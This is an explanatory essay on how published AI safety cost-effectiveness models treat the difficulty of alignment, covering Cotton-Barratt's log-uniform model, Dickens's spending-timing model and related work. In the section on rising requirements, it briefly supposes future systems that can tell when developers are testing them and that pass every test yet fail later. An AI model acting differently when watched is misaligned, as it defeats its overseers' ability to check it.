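# How published AI safety cost-effectiveness models represent the difficulty of alignment

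## What these models calculate and where difficulty enters

A cost-effectiveness model of AI safety estimates how much a given sum of money, or a given amount of research, lowers the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. The catastrophe is usually existential, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. Safety work includes research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and attempts to influence how companies and governments develop AI. The published models come from economists and from researchers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the uses of money and labour that do the most good. Some of these researchers ask whether AI safety deserves funds that could otherwise buy malaria nets, while others assume it does and ask how fast to spend.

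Most of these models are versions of one formula:

good done per dollar = (chance of catastrophe × share of that chance the money removes × value at stake) ÷ cost

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, spending $1 billion removes a hundredth of that risk, and only the 8 billion people now alive count. The spending then lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which on average saves 8 million lives at $125 each. If the same spending removes only a ten-thousandth of the risk, each life saved costs $12,500.

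People at least survey experts about the chance of catastrophe, and the value at stake is a question for ethics or for economists who study what people pay to avoid dying. There is very little evidence about the middle factor. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, notes that a randomized trial is impossible because nobody can create several worlds and try a different safety strategy in each.

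Discussions of AI safety spending can easily leave out the middle factor, which is how much each dollar reduces the risk. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, and that this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on AI risk, depending on how effective the spending is. One reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten), objected that the summary gave no figure for this effectiveness: "That has to be modeled somehow, right?"

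### Required effort and the success curve

How much risk a dollar removes depends on how much work the problem takes. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple model in a 2014 essay on problems of unknown difficulty. In it, work on a problem achieves nothing until the total reaches a threshold of D units of resources, at which point the problem is completely solved. In AI safety, D is the required effort, meaning the total safety work, in money or research, needed to make advanced AI safe. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten, so a modeller describes it with a probability distribution, here called the difficulty distribution.

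Let E be total effort, all the safety work that anyone does before the deadline, which is the arrival of advanced AI. AI goes well if the required effort turns out to be no larger than the total:

F(E) = P(D ≤ E)

F is the success curve. A donor who adds a small amount c raises the chance of success from F(E) to F(E + c), a gain of roughly c × F′(E), where F′(E) is the slope of the curve at E, or the marginal value of effort. If advanced AI is certain to arrive, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − F(E), so the donor removes a share of it equal to c × F′(E) ÷ (1 − F(E)). This share is the middle factor of the general formula.

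Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, values work on a risk as the chance of facing that risk times the chance that one more unit of work solves it. The second chance depends on the total resources people will have put in by the time they need a solution. The value of a grant made today therefore depends partly on what later donors give, so the modeller has to forecast their giving as well as the difficulty of the problem.

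Two people can agree on the height of the success curve at a given level of effort and disagree about its slope. Under every belief in this table, the chance of success is 50% if total effort reaches $10 billion. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Belief about the required effort D | Success at $10 billion | Success at $11 billion | Gain from the extra $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between $9 billion and $11 billion, every value equally likely | 50% | 100% | 50 percentage points |
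| Between $1 billion and $100 billion, every doubling equally likely | 50% | 52.1% | 2.1 percentage points |
| Half the probability below $1 billion, half above $100 billion | 50% | 50% | none |

Someone who holds the last belief thinks alignment is either easy enough for existing work to solve or so hard that another billion in funding would make no difference. This view is reasonable, and it implies that a marginal donation is worthless. An expert survey that covered only the probability of catastrophe could not distinguish people who hold this belief from those who hold the others.

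In the extreme case, a modeller enters D as a single number. The success curve then becomes a step, so extra money either brings success or has no effect. In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, finm (2024) worries that people who believe the world is just one push short of solving alignment overrate the odds that their own push will decide the outcome. Cotton-Barratt replied that a single estimate can also make people undervalue their work. If the estimate is beyond what donors can reach, the model values their work at zero, even though the problem might be easier than they think.

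Cotton-Barratt admits that the threshold is a simplification, because resources differ in kind and researchers can be lucky or unlucky. finm adds that a partial solution may be worth something. Neither point is a serious problem for F(E), which can also mean the chance that things go well given E, with or without a sharp threshold.

Charitable funders seldom write down a slope, but many use one implicitly when they score causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, defines tractability as the percentage of a problem solved per percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness as the percentage increase in resources per dollar. For an all-or-nothing problem, these are E × F′(E) and 1/E, so their product is the slope, F′(E). In the comments, Kwa says the common assumption that tractability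 hardly varies comes from not knowing where the threshold for success lies, when it could be anywhere across many orders of magnitude. Another commenter describes a case where people had a better idea of where the threshold lay. When Covid appeared, increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have produced a vaccine and distributed it to billions of people, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have.

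### Would anyone notice success?

One of Cotton-Barratt's examples of a hard problem is building an economically efficient fusion reactor. Whoever builds one will know it, so if the world has spent z on fusion and has no such reactor, D must be larger than z. The modeller should then delete the part of the distribution below z and scale up the rest, which raises the chance that the next unit of effort succeeds from F′(z) to F′(z) ÷ (1 − F(z)). For the belief in the table that runs from $1 billion to $100 billion, half the distribution is gone after $10 billion without a solution, and the next billion's chance of success is 4.1% instead of 2.1%.

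Alignment may not work like this, because a system can pass every test its developers think of and still fail later in a situation that none of the tests covered. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens 2021) therefore treats whether researchers have done enough as unknown until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level abilities across the board. On that view, the lack of an announced solution is not evidence that D exceeds the work done so far. Conditioning on "not solved yet" would be a mistake, because it would exclude the worlds in which the problem is easy enough that existing work already suffices, and would double the apparent value of the next billion dollars in the example above.

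Alignment probably lies between the two. Researchers recognise some failures, and if they keep finding new ones, they have reason to doubt the smallest values of D. This justifies a partial update, but neither formula includes one.

The distinction also affects the value of success. When people can recognise a solution and will use it from then on, someone will usually find it eventually, so extra work mainly brings the date forward. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt estimates the benefit of a marginal dollar in such cases as kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, z is total spending so far and k is tractability. Later funders can also spend the money they save on something else, which adds a smaller benefit. A related formula, applied to fusion with rough guesses for the inputs, gives $22 of benefit per dollar. Safety work instead has a deadline after which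 finishing is useless, and in the simplest models finishing early brings no extra benefit. When Cotton-Barratt raised the speed-up point in reply to finm, he made an exception for solutions needed by a particular time, and finm answered that this was the case intended.

### Fixed and rising requirements

So far D has been a single unknown number that does not change as researchers work towards it. Cotton-Barratt and Dickens both use this kind of fixed requirement.

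A rising requirement grows as AI systems become more capable. Methods that work for a chatbot may be inadequate for a system that plans over months or can tell when its developers are testing it. If A is the capability of the systems in use, success requires E ≥ D(A), so work that was sufficient one year can be too little the next. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) comes close to this by letting the stock of research lose relevance as the dominant approach to AI changes. However, that stock shrinks over time even if capabilities stand still.

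### Basis points and simulations

Modellers report their results in lives, dollars or percentages, so the results are hard to compare. Basis points per billion dollars is a convenient common unit. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so an intervention that scores 5 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points for each billion dollars spent. The belief in the table that gave a gain of 2.1 percentage points corresponds to a score of about 207.

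Many sources use the inverse, dollars per basis point. In *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%...* (2021), an Effective Altruism Forum question about the value of reducing existential risk by one basis point, the user Linch was comfortable funding projects at around $100 million per basis point and leaned against funding them at $1 billion. These prices correspond to 10 and 1 basis points per billion dollars. Linch later called them off-the-cuff and "very not robust".

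Such figures are easy to misread because some are prices and others are valuations. According to Sempere, the foundation Open Philanthropy once valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point. That figure is the worth of a basis point compared with other good uses of money. It is separate from the cost of buying one, and only the cost depends on the difficulty of alignment. Sempere compares this to a pair of headphones that gives its owner at least $6,000 of benefit, when excellent ones sell for under $500.

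Since nearly every input is uncertain, some modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from a distribution the modeller has chosen, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of results and an average. When inputs range over several orders of magnitude, the high draws largely determine that average. If an intervention is equally likely to remove 1, 10 or 100 basis points per billion dollars, the median is 10 but the mean is 37.

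A simulation that draws risk reduction per dollar from a wide distribution represents uncertainty about the effect of spending, but it may not represent difficulty. Unless the model makes that effect depend on total spending, the second billion dollars reduces risk by exactly as much as the first.

### From an explicit difficulty parameter to none

Eight published models, or groups of models, are detailed enough for a reader to find the step from spending to risk or see that it is missing. They differ mostly in how much of the success curve the modeller specifies.

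Cotton-Barratt and Dickens start from a distribution over D. Cotton-Barratt gives every tenfold range of required effort the same probability (a log-uniform distribution), while Dickens puts a bell curve on the logarithm of the required effort (a log-normal distribution). Cook and Corlouer specify the success curve directly, as an S that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, with easy, medium and hard settings. Jones has the removable risk fall exponentially as spending rises. Each further unit of spending removes the same fraction of the removable risk that remains, so the first dollar reduces risk the most.

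The next group of models assumes the effect directly. The modeller enters the risk reduction as an input, with no difficulty parameter behind it. One of Sempere's estimates starts from a guess that the whole AI safety community has removed between 0.01% and 2% of existential risk, then divides by what the community has cost. Several philanthropic and government estimates have the same structure, as does the 2023 cross-cause model from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes. The organisation's 2026 model for dividing money among funds, described in its *Methodology*, takes this approach further.

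Field-building models estimate how many years of research a training programme adds, but don't link that research to risk. Sempere thinks intermediate outputs of this sort, such as papers or policy contacts, are more practical to estimate than existential risk. But a funder choosing between a programme that produces papers and one that produces policy contacts still has to compare the two, either by estimating how each affects risk or by judging their relative value directly.

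## Cotton-Barratt's model: equal odds for every order of magnitude of difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's 2014 model is the earliest of the eight and the easiest to compute. It is meant for one-off problems that don't resemble anything people have already solved, such as writing down a concrete description of human values. It isn't needed for planning a task like proofreading a 100,000-word book, where the first few pages are a good guide to the rest. Early progress on a research question can be a poor guide, because one sub-question may contain nearly all of the difficulty.

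### From ignorance to a formula

Cotton-Barratt starts with someone who understands nothing about the problem, including the scale of its difficulty. Their beliefs about the difficulty should therefore have the same shape whether they count in dollars or in billions of dollars, which implies a power law. If z units of work then fail to solve the problem, the beliefs become a Pareto distribution, and the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/z. A small α means that very high difficulties remain plausible. Real beliefs seldom fit a Pareto distribution, because it implies some chance of success in the next minute even when researchers can see that they are nowhere near a solution, and it assigns no probability to the problem being impossible.

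His main model asks for less. It applies to anyone who cannot name a difficulty X such that the required effort D has more than a 30% chance of lying between X and 10X. If people this uncertain plot their beliefs with difficulty on a logarithmic scale, they should get a broad, smooth curve, probably with one peak. Cotton-Barratt approximates the curve with a flat box that runs from a, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to b, the most that could plausibly be necessary. In his own illustration the box stays within about a factor of two of the curve over the central range. A flat box on a logarithmic scale is a log-uniform distribution, and its success curve is:

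F(E) = ln(E/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

Raising total effort from z to z′ therefore adds ln(z′/z) ÷ ln(b/a) to the chance of success, so every doubling adds the same amount. The marginal value of a dollar is 1 ÷ (z × ln(b/a)), which is inversely proportional to the total. A dollar added to $10 billion raises the chance of success by a tenth as much as a dollar added to $1 billion. A log-uniform distribution must span at least three and a third orders of magnitude to pass the 30% test, so no doubling can add more than about 9 percentage points.

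If people would have recognised a solution and have not seen one after spending z, then z takes the place of a, and the chance that more work succeeds becomes ln(z′/z) ÷ ln(b/z). Suppose the world has spent $1 billion without success, the required effort could be as high as $10,000 billion, and a donor adds $0.1 billion. The donor's chance of solving the problem is:

ln(1.1) ÷ ln(10,000) = 0.095 ÷ 9.21 ≈ 1.0%

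If nobody could tell whether the first $1 billion had been enough, the modeller would have to keep the lower end of the range, a. With a at $1 million, there is a 43% chance that existing work already suffices, and the donor's $0.1 billion adds only 0.6 percentage points.

Both figures assume that no money arrives after the donor's. If other funders will bring the total to $100 billion before the deadline, and difficulties still range from $1 billion to $10,000 billion, the same $0.1 billion adds about 0.011 percentage points. That is about 11 basis points per billion dollars, compared with about 1,000 in the first calculation.

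### What an earlier solution is worth

To value work that only brings a solution forward, Cotton-Barratt first considers a sole funder who can spend a dollar on research now or earn a year's interest on it first. Total research by the end of next year is the same either way. Spending now gives a k/z chance of having the solution a year sooner but forgoes the interest. If a year's benefit is worth B and the interest rate is i, the expected benefit equals the lost interest when total spending z reaches kB/i. With 3% interest and k at 1/15, a society should keep spending early until its total spending is about twice the annual benefit of a solution.

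When other people also fund the work, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R years, where R is annual spending at the time someone finds it. Cotton-Barratt assumes that this other funding grows at a steady rate and doesn't respond to the donation. Under a log-uniform distribution, steady growth makes the chance of success the same every year until spending reaches b. The expected benefit of a dollar is then roughly:

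pB ÷ (R₀ × ln(b/z))

Here R₀ is current annual spending and p is the probability that the problem is solved before spending reaches b. The growth rate cancels out. The figure of $22 per dollar for fusion comes from this formula.

The speed-up formula doesn't apply to every problem. Cotton-Barratt gives the exception of a cipher that protects a single message, where the techniques for breaking it will have no later use. The formula also doesn't suit AI safety with a known deadline, but in his 2024 reply to finm, Cotton-Barratt added that uncertainty about when other technologies will arrive may restore the benefit of speed. If advanced AI has a 5% chance of arriving in a particular year, having a solution ready one year sooner protects against that 5%. A modeller could then keep the formula and set B to the loss avoided multiplied by the chance that AI arrives in the year gained. Cotton-Barratt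 and coauthors drafted a fuller paper on the value of speeding up research but never published it.

### From one problem to a whole field

AI safety may be a collection of problems. For such fields, Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns", under which each doubling of a field's resources produces about the same benefit. If the problems are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude of difficulty, and hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, then about as many problems will cost around $10 million to solve as around $1 million. The two groups will be about equally valuable in total, but the harder group will cost ten times as much to solve. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each tenfold increase in money will therefore produce about the same benefit.

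For a single problem, the logarithmic curve represents the modeller's uncertainty about its difficulty, and actual results stay at zero until the problem is solved. Across a field of many problems, actual results should follow a logarithmic curve. Cotton-Barratt excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next best, and recommends the single-problem model for them. If safe AI depends on one central insight, the logarithmic law for fields does not apply.

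Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also tested a field where they work on all the problems in parallel. His spreadsheet had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. The law predicts that an extra unit of work should achieve a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200, and in the spreadsheet it achieved about a quarter as much. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the return fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of the predicted 2, because the field was running out of problems. When the spreadsheet had 200 problems, the return fell by a factor of 1.9. He doubts that this departure from the law matters much in practice, since in most real fields more work opens up more questions.

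*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) draws its evidence from drug approvals, experience curves (which track costs as cumulative production grows), quality of life and the history of research. The drug figures show sharply diminishing returns. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. This would confirm logarithmic returns only if cumulative research spending had also risen about a hundredfold. The decline stopped around 2010 and approvals per dollar then rose slightly, although the newer drugs had fewer eligible patients.

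Crop yields are harder to interpret. An OECD discussion of research productivity describes a disagreement over cases where constant research effort produced constant absolute gains in yield. Returns in these cases are linear if gains are measured in tonnes per hectare, which contradicts the law, but they diminish roughly as the law predicts if gains are measured as percentage growth. The same choice of measure arises in AI safety, where it is harder to make because there is no agreed unit of output.

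*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, treats logarithmic returns as one case of a more general model. If the opportunities in a field follow a power law and funders take the best first, the value of the marginal dollar falls as E^(−η), where E is total spending and η depends on how quickly good opportunities give way to mediocre ones. Returns are logarithmic when η = 1, so doubling total spending halves the value of the next dollar. Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic returns for its grants by default, but in 2021 it used η = 0.375 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, which means a doubling reduces the value of the next dollar by only 23%. Cotton-Barratt replied that the log-uniform assumption still seemed right to him for the difficulty of important breakthroughs. He thought a power law might suit opportunities to fund research, because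 a funder who advertises can always find more mediocre research to fund.

### Preparing for early AI

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper on allocating risk mitigation uses the 1/E rule to decide which future to prepare for. It compares safety work aimed at scenarios where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work aimed at scenarios where it arrives 20 to 70 years away. If AI comes early, the world will have had less time to work on safety. Total effort will be smaller, so each extra unit of work will matter more. Cotton-Barratt writes the value of "soon" work relative to "later" work as a product of three ratios:

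(chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ its relevance to later) × (total effort by the later deadline ÷ total effort by the soon deadline)

The width of the difficulty distribution has little effect on a comparison between two problems. Even if the difficulty of one spans six orders of magnitude and the other three, the comparison changes only by a factor of two. A funder can therefore use this formula to choose between scenarios without deciding how hard alignment is.

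Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Early scenarios seemed less than a quarter as likely as later ones, but work on them came out about three times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt then made the opposite assumption about other people's efforts, that work done today attracts more work and a 1% boost to a field lasts indefinitely. Under this assumption, the comparison depends on how much work each scenario has received so far, and the result is 0.66, which makes work on later scenarios about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two.

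Each ratio had only five to eight estimates, and they varied widely. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first version gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges in the appendix that the result also depends heavily on the assumption of a logarithmic success curve. If marginal value instead falls as E^(−0.375), the rate Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell, the median estimates give about 0.8, which favors later scenarios. The general argument applies to any curve with diminishing returns, but it favors early scenarios only if returns diminish fairly steeply.

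### The model the Global Priorities Project proposed

The Global Priorities Project, the Oxford group for which Cotton-Barratt did much of this work, planned to turn it into a full model of what extra resources achieve in AI safety. Its proposal to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on AI risk, described a joint probability distribution over when human-level AI arrives, what architecture produces it and how soon better systems replace it. The project would estimate the inputs from existing forecasts, expert interviews and a study of how well people in the past had predicted what would help with future challenges. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $119,670 for "Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety". No full model appears to have followed.

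*How much does work in AI safety help the world* introduced the group's small interactive calculator on the Effective Altruism Forum. A user enters the total existential risk from advanced AI, the size of the safety research community when such AI arrives, and the share of bad outcomes that doubling this community would avert. The calculator returns the chance that one person's career averts a catastrophe. For example, if the risk is 10%, the community will have 1,000 members and doubling it would avert a tenth of the bad outcomes, one more member has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, assuming logarithmic returns.

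This calculation no longer includes difficulty. Users enter an assumed effect of a doubling directly, although they could derive it from a and b. One reader, who had been confused about the final probability, complained of now being confused about the inputs. Others answered that the inputs are at least easier to have intuitions about. Another reader objected that early work is probably worth more per person than work done near the end, and Cotton-Barratt guessed that this would change the answer by less than a factor of ten.

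### How much the bounds matter

A modeller who uses the log-uniform distribution has to choose a and b with little evidence for either. The table repeats the earlier example, with $1 billion already spent without success, and varies only the upper bound.

| Upper bound b | Total effort needed for a 50% chance of success | Chance that an extra $0.1 billion succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $3.2 billion | 4.1% |
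| $100 billion | $10 billion | 2.1% |
| $10,000 billion | $100 billion | 1.0% |
| $1,000,000 billion | $1,000 billion | 0.7% |

Between the first row and the last, the upper bound rises 100,000-fold and the donor's chance falls sixfold. The chance depends on the logarithm of the upper bound, so a bad guess about the hardest plausible case has a limited effect. This is why Cotton-Barratt thinks tractability usually matters less than how large or how neglected a problem is.

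The lower bound can matter much more. If the true minimum is $50 billion and the world will spend only $20 billion before the deadline, a further $0.1 billion achieves nothing. Cotton-Barratt gives a milder version, in which a task combines an unknown part with a known amount of routine work. Success is impossible until the routine work is complete, and much of the probability may lie just above that point. In AI safety, the routine part might be testing and security that every developer would need whatever the solution is. At the upper end, people may know a slow but reliable method, which creates a spike in probability at the cost of that method. Returns near the minimum or the spike are far from logarithmic.

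The problem may also have no solution. In a discussion of the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a cross-post of the first essay, Cotton-Barratt suggests multiplying the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that safe superintelligence is possible would halve every probability in the last column of the table.

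Thomas Kwa used the weak influence of difficulty to derive a general bound on tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* takes as its baseline a problem where one doubling of resources brings a 10% chance of success. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most problems that people can solve in principle are easier than this, and gives starting a colony on Mars as an example. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would certainly be solved after one doubling, and such opportunities are rare. Most problems should therefore be within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction.

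When a commenter asked whether this assumes its conclusion, Kwa answered that it assumes tractability changes little with neglectedness, which implies the conclusion. The bound fails for problems where that assumption is false. Clearing a pile of rubbish, for example, takes about the same effort per load throughout, so its returns are linear. Other exceptions are problems that may have no solution and problems, such as teleportation, that nobody has a plan for solving. A commenter linked this last exception to AI, citing Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had said the institute saw no promising angle on the core problem. Anyone who agrees with that has reason to place alignment outside Kwa's range.

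Even inside the range, a factor of a hundred is large for a cost-effectiveness estimate. It is the difference between saving a life for $125 and saving one for $12,500 in the example that opened the previous section. Kwa's argument is useful against someone who dismisses a problem of enormous scale as thousands of times less tractable than other problems, but it doesn't settle whether AI safety is a better use of money than malaria nets.

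### What failure reveals about difficulty

In Cotton-Barratt's model, a problem's estimated difficulty rises as spending fails to solve it. If the possible difficulties run from $1 billion to $10,000 billion, the median required effort is $100 billion. If the world spends $100 billion without success, the median rises to $1,000 billion. As long as the problem remains unsolved, the chance that the next dollar solves it falls at first, then rises once spending passes about 37% of b, the upper limit on difficulty. It rises because the model assumes that spending b always solves the problem. A funder who has spent nearly b without success would do better to suspect that b was set too low.

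Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, gives an economic model of a researcher who spends resources to think up approaches and divides effort among them. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the problem as a whole is either easy or hard. Valid approaches succeed quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard, while flawed ones never succeed. The researcher can't observe whether an approach is valid or how hard the problem is, so a failure could mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard.

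Suppose, using invented numbers, that an approach has a 50% chance of being valid and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. A valid approach takes an average of one unit of effort to solve an easy problem and ten to solve a hard one. After two units without success on the first approach, the chance that it is valid has dropped to 32%, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 62%. A fresh approach is now three times as promising as the old one, but about a fifth less promising than the first approach was at the start, because the problem is now more likely to be hard.

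Wu proves that the best strategy in this situation is to alternate between new approaches and ones the researcher had abandoned. Going back would never make sense if the difficulty were known. When it is unknown, each failure elsewhere makes the problem seem harder, which partly explains why the abandoned approaches failed. The researcher should also spend longer on existing approaches before starting another new one. For AI safety, this suggests that the failure of one research programme should make a funder less optimistic about the others, but also less inclined to give up on the failed one permanently. Wu assumes that the researcher recognises a breakthrough when it comes, so the theory applies to alignment only as far as alignment researchers can recognise success.

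Cotton-Barratt's model counts all effort equally towards the threshold, whereas in Wu's the chance of success also depends on how researchers divide their effort among approaches. Wu considers an investor who pays an entrepreneur with a share of the rewards. Both want success as soon as possible, but the entrepreneur stays too long with each approach and tries too few new ones. Two grants of the same size can therefore have different chances of success, even when funders agree on how difficult the problem is.

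## Dickens's model: an unknown research bill

Cotton-Barratt's model gives the chance that a particular grant succeeds. In 2021, Michael Dickens, a donor and writer in the effective altruism movement, built a model to find out whether donors should spend faster if they expect advanced AI sooner.

In the model, one fund represents all donors who support AI safety. Once a decade for 200 years, it chooses what share of its capital to spend on safety research and invests the rest. AGI arrives at an unknown date. If the fund's total research spending by then is at least a required amount, D, the AGI is friendly and humanity survives; otherwise, everyone dies. If humanity survives, the fund can spend its remaining capital on other good things, and the resulting welfare equals the logarithm of that capital.

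The best schedule is the one with the highest expected welfare, which is the sum over all decades of:

P(AGI arrives in decade t) × F(Eₜ) × ln(Kₜ)

Here Eₜ is total research spending by decade t and Kₜ is the capital left. Spending more raises F(Eₜ) and lowers Kₜ. If the fund spends a share s of its capital in one decade and earns an annual return r on the rest, it starts the next decade with (1 − s)(1 + r)¹⁰ times as much capital.

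The user supplies six inputs:

- the fund's starting capital
- the annual return on its investments
- the median research spending required to make AGI safe
- the spread of that requirement
- the median date of AGI
- the spread of that date

### The log-normal success curve

Both unknowns, the required effort and the date of AGI, have log-normal distributions. For the required effort, this gives the success curve:

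F(E) = Φ((ln E − ln m) ÷ σ)

The median requirement, m, is the amount of research that has an even chance of being enough. The spread, σ, measures the modeller's uncertainty. There is a 68% chance that D lies within a factor of e^σ of m, so σ = 0.69 means a factor of 2 and σ = 2.3 means a factor of 10. The expression in brackets is the distance between total effort and the median on a logarithmic scale, in units of σ. Φ converts this distance into a probability, the share of a standard bell curve below that point.

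The spread alone can greatly change what extra money achieves. In this table the median requirement is always $10 billion, and only σ varies. The figures are invented for illustration.

| D has a 68% chance of being within | Success at $1 billion | Success at $2 billion | Gain from doubling $1 billion | Gain from doubling $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 of the median (σ = 0.69) | 0.04% | 1.0% | 1.0 points | 34.1 points |
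| A factor of 3 (σ = 1.10) | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.3 points | 23.6 points |
| A factor of 10 (σ = 2.30) | 15.9% | 24.2% | 8.4 points | 11.8 points |
| A factor of 100 (σ = 4.61) | 30.9% | 36.3% | 5.5 points | 6.0 points |

Uncertainty about D makes a further doubling of spending less valuable if the world has already spent $10 billion, but some uncertainty makes it more valuable if the world has spent only $1 billion. In the second case, a donor who is confident that the bill is about $10 billion will see little point in raising the total to $2 billion, while a less confident donor will think $2 billion might be enough. A small extra sum is worth most when e^σ equals the ratio of the median bill to current spending, which is ten in this case.

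The spread also determines where diminishing returns begin. The value of each extra dollar rises until total effort reaches m × e^(−σ²) and falls after that. With a $10 billion median, returns start to diminish at $6.2 billion if the spread is a factor of 2, and at about $50 million if it is a factor of 10. Doubling effort adds the most probability around the median and less further from it, whereas under a log-uniform distribution every doubling between the bounds adds the same amount. The two curves are similar when the modeller is very unsure. A log-normal distribution passes Cotton-Barratt's 30% test only if e^σ is at least about 20, and then no doubling adds more than about 9 percentage points, the same limit as for his own curve.

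Dickens points out that a log-normal distribution leaves a real chance that the median is wrong by a factor of ten, but gives very little probability to much larger errors. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years and a 95% chance within 300 must be almost certain that it will arrive by the year 5000. He puts the probability at 99.995%, but the distribution gives about 99.95%. The same holds for difficulty. If $10 billion has a 50% chance of being enough and $100 billion has a 95% chance, there is only a 1 in 2,000 chance that the problem takes more than $1,000 billion. People who think alignment may have no solution would usually give that possibility a much higher probability, which they would have to add to the model separately.

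### How fast to spend

The published results cover three median dates for AGI.

| Median date of AGI | Best spending schedule |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | About 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI has not arrived |
| Around 2050 | A peak of about 3% a year |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

The fund should generally invest its capital and spend none of it while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade. Once the median estimate for AGI's arrival is a few decades away, the fund should begin spending about 30% of its capital per decade, then slow down if that date passes without AGI. Dickens concludes that shorter timelines justify faster spending, but he calls this a toy model and warns that it could be wrong.

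These cases differ only in the median date. Dickens reports no results for an easier or harder alignment problem. The essay also does not give the median requirement, its spread, the starting capital or the investment return, and refers readers to his Python program instead. Someone reading only the essay therefore cannot check the assumption about difficulty behind the three schedules.

A simplified version with a single decision suggests that this assumption matters. Suppose a fund has $10 billion, AGI is about to arrive, and the required spending has a 68% chance of being within a factor of ten of its median. If the fund counts its leftover capital in dollars, it does best to spend 49% of its money when the median is $100 million, 76% when it is $1 billion and 93% when it is $100 billion. In the full model, a fund can also invest and spend more later, so greater difficulty could either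 raise or lower spending in the current decade.

The median date of 2050 came from a review of expert surveys by the research group AI Impacts. LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also had a median of 2050 in June 2026, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Even the ten-year case is too slow for a donor who agrees with them, and a model with one decision per decade cannot show how to divide spending between this year and next.

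### Money left over after AGI

The low spending rates depend heavily on the value assigned to leftover capital. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave this capital no value and only minimised the chance of extinction. Shorter timelines still justified faster spending, but the fund spent a much larger share of its capital each decade. When investment returns were low and AGI was near, it spent a little each decade and then its entire remaining budget at once, usually in the decade of greatest risk or shortly before. When returns were high or AGI was far away, it always kept some money for later.

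The commenter William Kiely preferred the earlier version. He argued that if friendly AGI can protect humanity from all later risks, the future will be enormously valuable however much money the fund has left, so an altruistic fund should maximise the chance of friendly AGI. Kiely also found it odd that the fund could spend on only one cause before AGI but on any cause afterwards, and suggested a separate budget for AI safety. Dickens answered that he had no settled view of what the world would be like after AGI, and that allowing only one use for money before AGI kept the model simple enough to solve. He had added the value of leftover capital because it made his conclusion stronger, since it is unsurprising that a fund with no other use for its money should spend it quickly when AGI is near.

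This is a good defence of the claim that shorter timelines call for faster spending. It gives much less support to the 3% and 5% figures, because these also depend on exactly how the fund values its leftover money. The model takes the logarithm of that money and counts extinction as zero welfare, so the value of survival depends on the unit in which the fund measures its capital, which the essay does not state. If the fund has $10 billion and counts in billions, the logarithm is 2.3, and losing half of the money removes 30% of the value of survival. If it counts in dollars, the logarithm is 23, and the same loss removes only 3%. In the one-decision example with a median requirement of $10 billion, the fund should spend 88% of its capital if it counts in dollars and 44% if it counts in billions.

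Cook and Corlouer, who maximise only the chance of success and use an S-shaped curve, recommend spending between 5% and 35% a year. Dickens later reversed his assumption about leftover money. His *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), a model for deciding how fast to give away his own charitable fund, assumes that his money will no longer matter after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world. With a median estimate of seven years until then, the best plan in the model is to give away about 20% of his starting wealth in the first year and less each year after that.

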